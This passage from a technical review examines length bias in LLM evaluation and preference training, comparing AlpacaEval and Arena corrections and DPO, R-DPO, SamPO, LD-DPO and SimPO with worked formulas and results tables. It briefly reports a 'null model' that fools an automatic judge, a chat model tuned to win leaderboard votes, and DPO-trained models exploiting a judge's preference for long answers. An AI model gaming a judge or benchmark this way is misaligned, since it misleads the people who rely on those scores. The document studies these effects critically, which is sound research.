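The effect of style varies by task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the plain regression the default again for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. A length coefficient estimated on one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another. This also matters for AlpacaEval, whose regression gives each model a single length coefficient for all 805 instructions, whether they call for a sentence or an essay.

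### Where the regression can fail

A regression corrects only for the features it includes. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended style control to emojis and emotional tone after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Arena later began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns, so in May 2026 it added a term for each bias.

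AlpacaEval's correction does not adjust for any of these features or for a judge's preference for its own answers. Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was, and 45.5% when it judged itself. Dubois and colleagues found that all three judges ranked the five models they compared in the same order, so this bias may distort the size of the gap between two models more than it affects which one ranks higher.

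Developers can also train models directly to win votes. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard to optimise for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Such training can give a model features that please voters before anyone has added those features to the regression.

Another problem particularly affects comparisons between training objectives. The regression can estimate the effect of length only if the same model gives both long and short answers, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. In one of the paper's experiments, training lengthened Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers by an average of 1,883 characters, and the paper warns that the model's length-controlled score may be inaccurate.

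Suppose that a model's answers are so much longer than the baseline's that the transformed length difference is about 0.9 on every prompt, and that the model wins 67% of the time. A model term of 0 with a length coefficient of 0.8 fits these results, since $\sigma(0.72)$ is 0.67. A model term of 0.72 with a length coefficient of 0 fits them equally well, but the corrected win rate is 50% in the first case and 67% in the second. If an objective lengthens every answer, the corrected win rate could therefore still include the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers to provide comparisons at other lengths.

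The correction can also reward answers for being short. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers nearly always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many wins at equal length. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. To limit the effect, the published version adds a small penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. The same penalty makes the previous problem harder to fix, because it pushes the regression to attribute wins to the model instead of to length.

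Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a "null model" that returned the same uninformative text to every instruction. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, so the judge had failed even before the length correction. The correction added almost ten points, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the text being short. The attack shows that a high score is not proof of quality unless someone also reads the answers. It does not show that length-controlled scores are meaningless for ordinary models, and a preference objective is unlikely to produce such a text by accident.

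### When the extra length is useful

Like the calibration of reward scores, a regression on votes removes some real quality if longer answers tend to be better. LMSYS acknowledges this limit and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would therefore understate the improvement from an objective that taught a model to explain its answers.

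In their causal model, Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator: the choice of model affects length, and length affects the verdict. They do not claim that all length effects are spurious. Their correction estimates the part of the model's effect on the verdict that does not pass through length. This is the right quantity for someone asking whether an objective did more than lengthen answers, but it is less useful for choosing a chat model, because users will read the answers at their actual length.

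One response is to measure part of quality directly. Since 2026, Arena has offered a ranking that includes factual accuracy. It extracts claims from the answers and checks them against web sources, and Arena reports more than 2 million labelled claims so far. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score and people's preference for the rest (Arena, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*). Scoring on accuracy alone would create a length bias towards short answers, because a model can avoid false claims by making none. The ranking is optional, and its accuracy score covers only claims that can be checked online.

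### Matching answers by length

Another method is to compare answers of about equal length, which requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect. A simple version, the length-balanced win rate, splits the prompts into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, and gives both groups equal weight. Its weakness is that even a tiny group gets half the weight. If only ten of 805 answers are longer and all ten win, they contribute 50 points to the score. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, cutting GPT-4's answers short raised this metric by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. The metric also correlated less strongly with Chatbot Arena, at 0.95 compared with 0.98 for the regression.

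Hu and colleagues avoid the small groups by creating new baseline answers. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 answers to every instruction, one in each length range: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the baseline answer from the same range. Hu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-4's answers to three prompts and asked people to judge the same comparisons. "Enhanced" is the prompt that asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

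| Prompt | GPT-4 judge, raw | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People | GPT-4 judge, matched lengths | People, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

When answers were matched for length, the judge and the human raters agreed to within about one point on average. On the ordinary benchmark, the length-controlled win rate differed from the human votes by 24 points for the concise answers and 17 for the enhanced ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

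However, that comparison is not a fair test of the regression, because the people in the ordinary benchmark saw answers of unequal length and their votes include the effect that the regression is supposed to remove. Human votes on length-matched answers are a better standard. Compared with those votes, the length-controlled win rates are off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and the raw win rates by 13.6, 9.8 and 11.3. The regression improved on the raw win rate for all three prompts, though only slightly for the enhanced prompt, where it apparently removed some real quality along with the length effect.

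Matching lengths has weaknesses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may write a worse baseline answer when held to a set length than it would have written freely, and that GPT-4 also judges the answers. The length ranges are wide enough that a 20-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one, so length may still explain some of the concise answers' poor result.

Hu and colleagues also applied the method to a preference objective. They compared Tülu 2 models of three sizes before and after DPO, which lengthened the average answer by 39% to 45%. On the ordinary benchmark, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 6.5 for the 13-billion one and 8.3 for the 70-billion one. With matched lengths, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so about two thirds to five sixths of the improvement remained. This is a larger share than Singhal and colleagues found for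 the reward gains of their PPO models, although the two measures differ.

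## The case for summing log-probabilities in preference training

The standard DPO objective sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, and several critics attribute part of the extra length of DPO-trained models' answers to this. The main argument for keeping the sum is that it follows from the goal DPO is meant to reach, so dividing by length trains the model towards a different goal.

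### From a reward for whole responses to a sum over tokens

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is a high expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

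Both terms apply to whole responses. The reward is one number per response, and the KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to complete texts. The model that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, so the formula is hard to use directly. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

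$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The preference formula for reward models depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the two models' probabilities:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

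The score $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It contains a sum because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

Dividing by length breaks the cancellation. For the best model, the averaged score would be

$$\frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{T} - \frac{\beta \log Z(x)}{T}$$

When two responses differ in length, averaging divides their rewards and $Z(x)$ terms by different lengths. The $Z(x)$ terms then no longer cancel, and the difference between the averaged scores no longer equals the difference between the rewards.

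Averaging log-probabilities can shift the odds between two equally good responses because of their lengths. If response A has 50 tokens and response B has 200, equal rewards under the sum mean equal log-ratios, so the trained model keeps the reference model's odds between A and B. Under the average, equal scores mean equal log-ratios per token. If the log-ratio per token is 0.01, the sums are 0.5 for A and 2 for B, and training multiplies the odds of B over A by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. If it is −0.01, training divides those odds by the same factor.

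Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the summed form can express any reward that fits the preference formula, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. This includes rewards that ignore length, so if raters do not care about length, the ideal model's summed log-ratios will not depend on it either. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also supports the summed form. In its theory, standard DPO treats the complete response as one unit of feedback, which is natural when people judge complete responses. The number of tokens depends on how the model splits up text, which need not match the unit that people judge.

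The derivation describes the best possible model, given enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response. Real datasets have only one or a few pairs per prompt, and training stops well before this ideal. Length can affect the model during training.

### How length enters the sum

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a 300-token response by 0.01, which raises each token's probability by about 1%. The sum grows by 3. A 50-token response would need a rise of 0.06 per token for the same gain. Training can therefore satisfy the loss with little change per token when the chosen response is long. If the rejected response has 50 tokens and they also rise by 0.01 each, the difference between the two sums still grows by 2.5 (before multiplying by $\beta$), even though every token changed by the same amount. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language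 model, gives this effect as its reason for using the mean.

If the lengths were swapped, the chosen response would trail by 2.5. It would also trail if it were the longer one and every token's log-probability fell by 0.01. Summing magnifies small per-token changes in either direction, so it does not by itself favour longer responses.

To see how length affects learning, it helps to write out the update. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss, which is the following with the sum over tokens written out:

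$$\nabla L = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big) \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \nabla \log \pi(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \nabla \log \pi(y_{l,t}) \right]$$

The factor in front weights both responses equally. Before training, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half regardless of length. A 300-token chosen response then contributes 300 terms that raise token probabilities, while a 50-token rejected response contributes 50 that lower them.

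Many of the terms in the summed log-probability affect when the model stops. Raising the probability of any token before the last leaves less for the alternatives, including the end token. A long chosen response therefore teaches the model to continue at hundreds of positions, and a short rejected one teaches it not to stop where that response stopped. If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually longer, training pushes the model towards longer responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, states that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity if the chosen responses are systematically longer.

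Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overestimates the reward of a long chosen response and underestimates that of a short one, and that the overestimated pairs then contribute more to the updates. The formula supports this only in part. A long response does contribute more terms, but the weight they share shrinks as the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows, so a pair with an inflated lead soon has less influence.

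### An analysis of the gradient that proves less than it seems

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different explanation. They treat the loss as a function of the probabilities of the two responses and compare how sensitive it is to each:

$$\left| \frac{\partial L / \partial \pi(y_w \mid x)}{\partial L / \partial \pi(y_l \mid x)} \right| = \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}$$

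Longer responses usually have much lower probabilities, so the loss is more sensitive to the longer response in a pair. One argument is that training therefore concentrates on making that response more likely if it was chosen and less likely if it was rejected. Making a long rejected response less likely does not necessarily make the short chosen one more likely. On this view, verbosity comes mainly from long chosen responses.

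The equation is correct, but training changes the model's parameters, not the response probabilities directly. In the earlier example, response A had a log-probability of −50 and response B had one of −160, so the ratio is $e^{110}$ if B is the chosen response. If this ratio determined the updates, A would have almost no effect on training. However, a given change in the parameters moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount, which cancels the ratio. The loss is therefore equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of both responses, as the shared weight in Rafailov and colleagues' gradient shows. Length still affects the update because the log-probability of a longer response is a sum of more token terms.

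One of the paper's experiments also fits poorly with its conclusion. Liu, Bai and colleagues built a correction, LD-DPO, which gives less weight to the later tokens of the longer response in a pair. They tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose answers averaged 393 tokens after DPO. The correction shortened the answers by 41 tokens when applied only to chosen responses and by 42 when applied only to rejected ones. If long chosen responses were the main cause, the first reduction should have been much larger.

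### A length penalty inside the loss

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study the length problem in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small model, on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of only 5%. In TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. After DPO, the models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Answers were longer when the coefficient $\beta$ was smaller, which weakens the pull towards the reference model.

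Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward, which had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset. On answers that the trained models wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward, even for models trained with a length penalty. They interpret this as the implicit reward failing outside its training data, much as separate reward models do.

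Part of this correlation has a simpler explanation. When a text comes from the trained model itself, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence between the trained and reference models, which cannot be negative. The sum therefore tends to grow with length regardless of quality. *LaSeR* (2025) found that the summed log-ratio rose with the number of tokens within each of 32 solutions that a reasoning model wrote for one competition maths problem. The correlation is a good reason not to use the implicit reward to rank new answers of different lengths. It does less to explain why DPO lengthens answers, because standard DPO trains on fixed pairs and never scores the model's own answers.

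Their correction, usually called R-DPO, keeps the derivation and changes the reward. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha |y|$ from the reward in the original objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is a chosen strength. The same steps as before then lead to

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

When the chosen response is longer, the length term leaves less for the log-ratios to learn, even though its plus sign may look like a bonus for length. The total inside the parentheses has to account for the raters' choice, and the length term already accounts for some of it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

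With the length penalty, answers grew only slightly longer than before preference training. GPT-4 compared them with the chosen responses in the datasets. The penalty raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Park and colleagues found large improvements when they compared models whose answers had similar lengths. Penalised models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of unpenalised models with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The penalised models had also moved further from the reference model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the length penalty. It does show that a developer who uses the length penalty can weaken the KL penalty without getting the longer answers that would normally follow.

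In a longer run on the dialogue data, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as before training. After that, the answers kept growing but the win rate did not improve. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length and then failed to learn subtler features of quality.

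### Counting fewer of the longer response's tokens

The other corrections from 2024 leave the reward alone and change which tokens count. LD-DPO counts tokens fully up to the length of the shorter response in the pair, $T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$, and multiplies the log-probabilities of later tokens by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T_m} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t=T_m+1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

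Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\alpha = 0$ ignores everything beyond the shorter length.

Lu and colleagues proposed SamPO, which draws the same number of tokens, $T_m$, at random from each response in a pair and sums only their log-ratios.

Suppose again that the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 50, with a log-ratio of 0.01 on every token. Under DPO, the chosen response's total log-ratio is 2.5 higher. Under LD-DPO with $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 1.25 higher if the method treats the reference model's probabilities in the same way as the policy's. Under SamPO, the two totals are equal.

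The expected value of SamPO's sum is the response's mean log-ratio multiplied by the length of the shorter response. Although SamPO sums log-ratios, its expected margin is therefore a difference between two averages, rescaled for each pair, and it departs from the derivation in much the same way as averaging does. LD-DPO departs from it partly, because the discounted product is no longer the probability of a response. Of these corrections, only the penalty inside the loss still comes from solving a stated objective exactly.

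To test whether length alone could mislead DPO, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The chosen response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each and averaged its scores on five benchmarks with known answers. The starting model scored 49.7. DPO reached 51.0 on the pairs with longer chosen responses but fell to 40.6 on the others, where its score for following checkable instructions dropped from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO scored 50.8 and 49.7, respectively. These results show that DPO is highly sensitive to the direction of the length difference, at least in data this one-sided, but not that it lengthens responses regardless of the data.

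On the full dataset, the same model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 262 tokens before training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. Its length-controlled win rate was 15.0% with DPO and 17.6% with SamPO. On TL;DR, however, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens compared with 54, though they won more often. In a test of a 72-billion-parameter model, human annotators accepted 78% of the answers after SamPO, 72% after DPO and 70% before either.

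Liu, Bai and colleagues compared the corrections on six models, all trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for three of these models, with average response lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Method | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% (167) | 38.3% (326) | 34.1% (373) |
| DPO | 12.6% (235) | 40.2% (393) | 35.6% (437) |
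| R-DPO | 12.2% (155) | 41.1% (318) | 38.9% (365) |
| SamPO | 14.6% (200) | 40.8% (368) | 37.1% (399) |
| LD-DPO | 16.8% (144) | 44.0% (308) | 40.9% (356) |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate on all six models. Its answers on this benchmark were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's, close to the abstract's 10–40%. However, the comparison favours LD-DPO because Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of its $\alpha$ but only one strength for R-DPO. They show the effect of these values on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which they also use to compare the methods.

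The best value was 0.3 for the instruction-tuned Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B, and 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the base versions. Ignoring the extra tokens completely was never best. Raters evidently liked some of the content beyond the shorter response's length, so a correction that discards it loses information about quality.

### When the model writes its own training pairs

The length problem gets worse in iterative DPO. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Any growth in length then carries over into the next round's data.

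In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without a length penalty, the model's AlpacaEval answers were about three times as long as those of the GPT-4 baseline. It won 57.6% of the raw comparisons but only 45.5% after the correction for length. Adding Park and colleagues' length term with $\alpha = 0.02$ from the second round kept the answers at about the baseline's length, with a raw win rate of 50.3% and a length-controlled one of 50.5%. The penalty therefore lowered the raw win rate by seven points and raised the corrected one by five, so its value depends on whether length control removes bias or useful detail.

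Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 72.0% to 73.7% after the first round, then fell to 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. The second round introduced the penalty, and shorter reasoning could explain the drop. But that round was also the first to use the model's own answers, and the paper does not report GSM8K accuracy for the unpenalised run. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that length and verbosity differ, and suggest penalising verbosity directly with a separate reward model.

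A later test was less favourable. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) added R-DPO and a separate length penalty to iterative DPO and found that both reduced length only to a limited extent. The paper proposes a competing method, so there was no particular reason to tune these two well.

### A 2026 replication

In the most careful recent test, *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgements by 227 identified annotators, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They measured answer length and how much better the implicit reward predicted annotators' choices on pairs with a large length difference than on other pairs. This gap is positive if the model has learned to rely on the annotators' preference for length, and negative if it now leans towards the shorter response.

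Their own method adds a term much like R-DPO's to the DPO loss. However, this term depends only on whether one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and its size is learned during training.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
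| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one shared term | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

R-DPO removed 77% and 89% of the growth in length, so the central result from 2024 holds. It also overcorrected, turning both gaps negative. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's on the small model and about equal on the larger one, which contradicts the claim that equalising token counts is enough to control verbosity. BA-DPO removed about half of the growth and left a gap close to zero. We cannot tell from this experiment which method gave the best answers, because the reward model that served as judge ranked the methods by answer length on the 8B model.

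### Who decides what length is worth

Critics often object that most of these corrections add a strength that the developer must set by hand, and that all of them assume in advance that length is a nuisance. The strengths used in experiments support the first objection. For the penalty inside the loss, Park and colleagues used 0.01 on dialogue and 0.05 on summaries when they compared answer lengths, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues used 0.02. Ferrara and colleagues had to lower the strength to 0.005 because 0.02 shortened answers to 138 tokens. The penalty grows with the difference in tokens, so a strength that suits 40-token summaries can overwhelm everything else when answers run to 300 tokens.

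At 0.02, the share of answers with markdown formatting also rose to 70%, higher than under DPO. Lamparth and colleagues describe this kind of substitution. A length penalty cannot prevent it because the penalty has no term for features other than length.

The first part of the objection does not apply to SamPO, which has no strength to set. But SamPO always compares equal numbers of tokens, even when the longer answer is better because it contains more information. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, notes that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well and that earlier corrections often went too far.

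Learning the strength from the data does not fully answer the objection either. Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference votes cannot separate the real value of length from a bias shared by all annotators. Each vote has the same probability whether long answers are truly better by 0.8 on the reward scale or are no better and every annotator overrates them by 0.8, so more votes of the same kind would not help. BA-DPO arrives at a particular value because training starts from the reference model with the bias term at zero, which by default attributes most of the shared preference to bias. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of starting point a normative decision.

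Plain DPO assumes the opposite, that annotators are unbiased and their whole preference for length reflects quality. No version of the objective is neutral about length, but an explicit coefficient at least makes the developer's assumption visible. Setting the coefficient well requires information from outside the votes, and Ferrara and colleagues suggest a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased. Where a program can check answers, *One Bias After Another* tests reward models more directly, by comparing a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer to the same maths question. The test requires only that length never lead the reward model to prefer the wrong answer.

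## The case for averaging log-probabilities in preference training

Averaging removes the token count from a response's score, so the loss compares two responses by their mean log-probability per token, and the developer has no length penalty to set. Dividing by length breaks the cancellation in DPO's derivation, so averaging needs another justification. Its supporters rely on an argument about how models generate text and on benchmark results.

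### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's implicit reward with the response's average log-probability under the trained model, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The loss contains no reference model. The new constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. If $\beta$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 1, and the chosen and rejected responses have average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0, the chosen response's score is higher by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is 0.6 short of the margin, so the pair still has a weight of $\sigma(0.6)$, or about 0.65, in the update.

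Meng and colleagues' main argument is that training should rank responses by their average log-probability, because that is the quantity that guides generation. DPO's implicit reward instead depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model give a response, although only the trained model generates text. Among training pairs that a DPO-trained model's implicit reward ranked correctly, they found that the model gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability in almost half. SimPO cannot have this mismatch because its reward is the average log-probability.

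The argument is weaker than it sounds, because only methods such as beam search compare texts by average log-probability. Chat models usually pick one token at a time without comparing complete answers. Meng and colleagues generated their test answers this way, using random sampling for AlpacaEval and the most probable token at each step for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts. The case for SimPO therefore depends mostly on its results.

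The SimPO paper compares SimPO with eight other objectives on four models, using UltraFeedback prompts. The two base models first learned from example answers, then trained on the dataset's own preference pairs. Each of the two instruction-tuned models wrote five answers per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as its training pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for SimPO, DPO and R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to the DPO loss.

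| Model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | Length of SimPO's answers relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | +26% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | +21% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | +13% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | −3% |

SimPO beat the best alternative by 3.6 to 4.8 points. On Arena-Hard, which had no correction for length, it beat DPO by 1.2 to 7.5 points. However, its AlpacaEval answers were longer than DPO's for three of the four models, so averaging did not make the models concise. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length, citing length-controlled win rates that are higher than its raw ones. For Mistral 7B Instruct, though, the raw rate was higher, at 34.8%.

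Leaving out the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. These savings do not depend on averaging. DPO can get most of the memory saving too, by computing the reference log-probabilities once before training, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does, after which it no longer needs the reference model.

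### Removing the division from SimPO

To find out which part of SimPO mattered, Meng and colleagues removed the division by length and, separately, the margin. Without the division, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for Mistral 7B Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral 7B Instruct, both well below DPO's. These models also wrote long, repetitive text. When only the margin was removed, the rates were 16.8% for Base and 30.9% for Instruct.

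Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the length of held-out responses and their average log-probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. For SimPO, this is also the correlation between reward and length, because the reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant. They interpret the correlation of 0.82 as a sign of length exploitation.

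The correlation predicts the length of a model's answers poorly. DPO had the higher correlation but produced shorter answers than SimPO, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the division by length made answers 22% to 26% longer in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, it made Mistral 7B Instruct's AlpacaEval answers 6% shorter.

This experiment shows that an objective without a reference model needs some correction for length, but not that DPO needs one. In the earlier example, response A has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50, and response B has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −160. If raters chose B, then under a loss based on raw sums B starts 110 behind, and training has to raise the probability of long text by an enormous factor. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so A and B both start at zero. This subtraction already removes most of the length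 effect that SimPO removes by dividing by length. *AlphaPO* (2025) describes SimPO's margin as a constant that replaces DPO's reference term, which varies from pair to pair.

RRHF used averaging in preference training in 2023, though *AlphaPO* credits ORPO, a method from 2024, with introducing it. As Meng and colleagues explain, RRHF applies a ranking penalty whenever the rejected response has the higher average log-probability. ORPO turns the average back into a probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and compares the odds of the two responses. Unlike SimPO, both methods also train the model directly to reproduce the chosen response.

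### Averaging with the reference model kept

Length-normalised DPO is a better test of averaging because it changes only the division. It keeps DPO's reference model and divides each response's log-ratio by that response's length:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

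Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with a mean log-ratio of 0.02, and the rejected one has 50 tokens with a mean of 0.04. The sums are 4 and 2, so standard DPO already ranks the pair correctly, but averaging ranks the rejected response higher. With typical coefficients of 0.1 for the sum and 5 for the average, the score differences are +0.2 and −0.1. The pair's weight in the update is then 0.45 under the sum and 0.52 under the average, so the averaged loss treats the pair as one the model still has to learn.

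The higher weight does not mean that every token gets a stronger push. Multiplying the coefficient by the weight, and dividing by length where the loss does so, gives the strength of the push on each token:

| Rule | Each chosen token, upwards | Each rejected token, downwards | Whole chosen response | Whole rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, β = 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Average, β = 5 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

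Summing the log-probabilities makes the long chosen response dominate the update. Averaging them gives the two responses equal influence, which Meng and colleagues consider an advantage, but it also gives each token of the short response four times the weight of a token in the long one. If raters had chosen the short response instead, only the average would have ranked the pair correctly.

Averages are also more sensitive to unusual tokens in short responses. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined how DPO changed the log-probability of each token in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the most negative change in a response was typically around −10. One such token lowers the sum by 10 whatever the response's length, but it lowers the average by 0.05 in a 200-token response and by 0.2 in a 50-token response,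 more than enough to reverse the ranking in the example.

When Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO, the results were mixed. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for Mistral 7B Base, almost equal to SimPO's 21.5%, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral 7B Instruct. They attribute this to the data, in which the chosen and rejected responses differed strongly in length for the Base model but were of similar length for the Instruct model. This explains why averaging did not help the Instruct model, but not why its win rate fell by five points. For two responses of equal length, averaging only changes the effective value of $\beta$, so the settings may have caused the drop.

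### The comparison in Tülu 3

The best-known evidence for length-normalised DPO comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models. The developers trained an early version of the model on UltraFeedback with several objectives and compared average benchmark scores. The model scored 55.7 before this training.

| Method | β | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Average score |
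|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |
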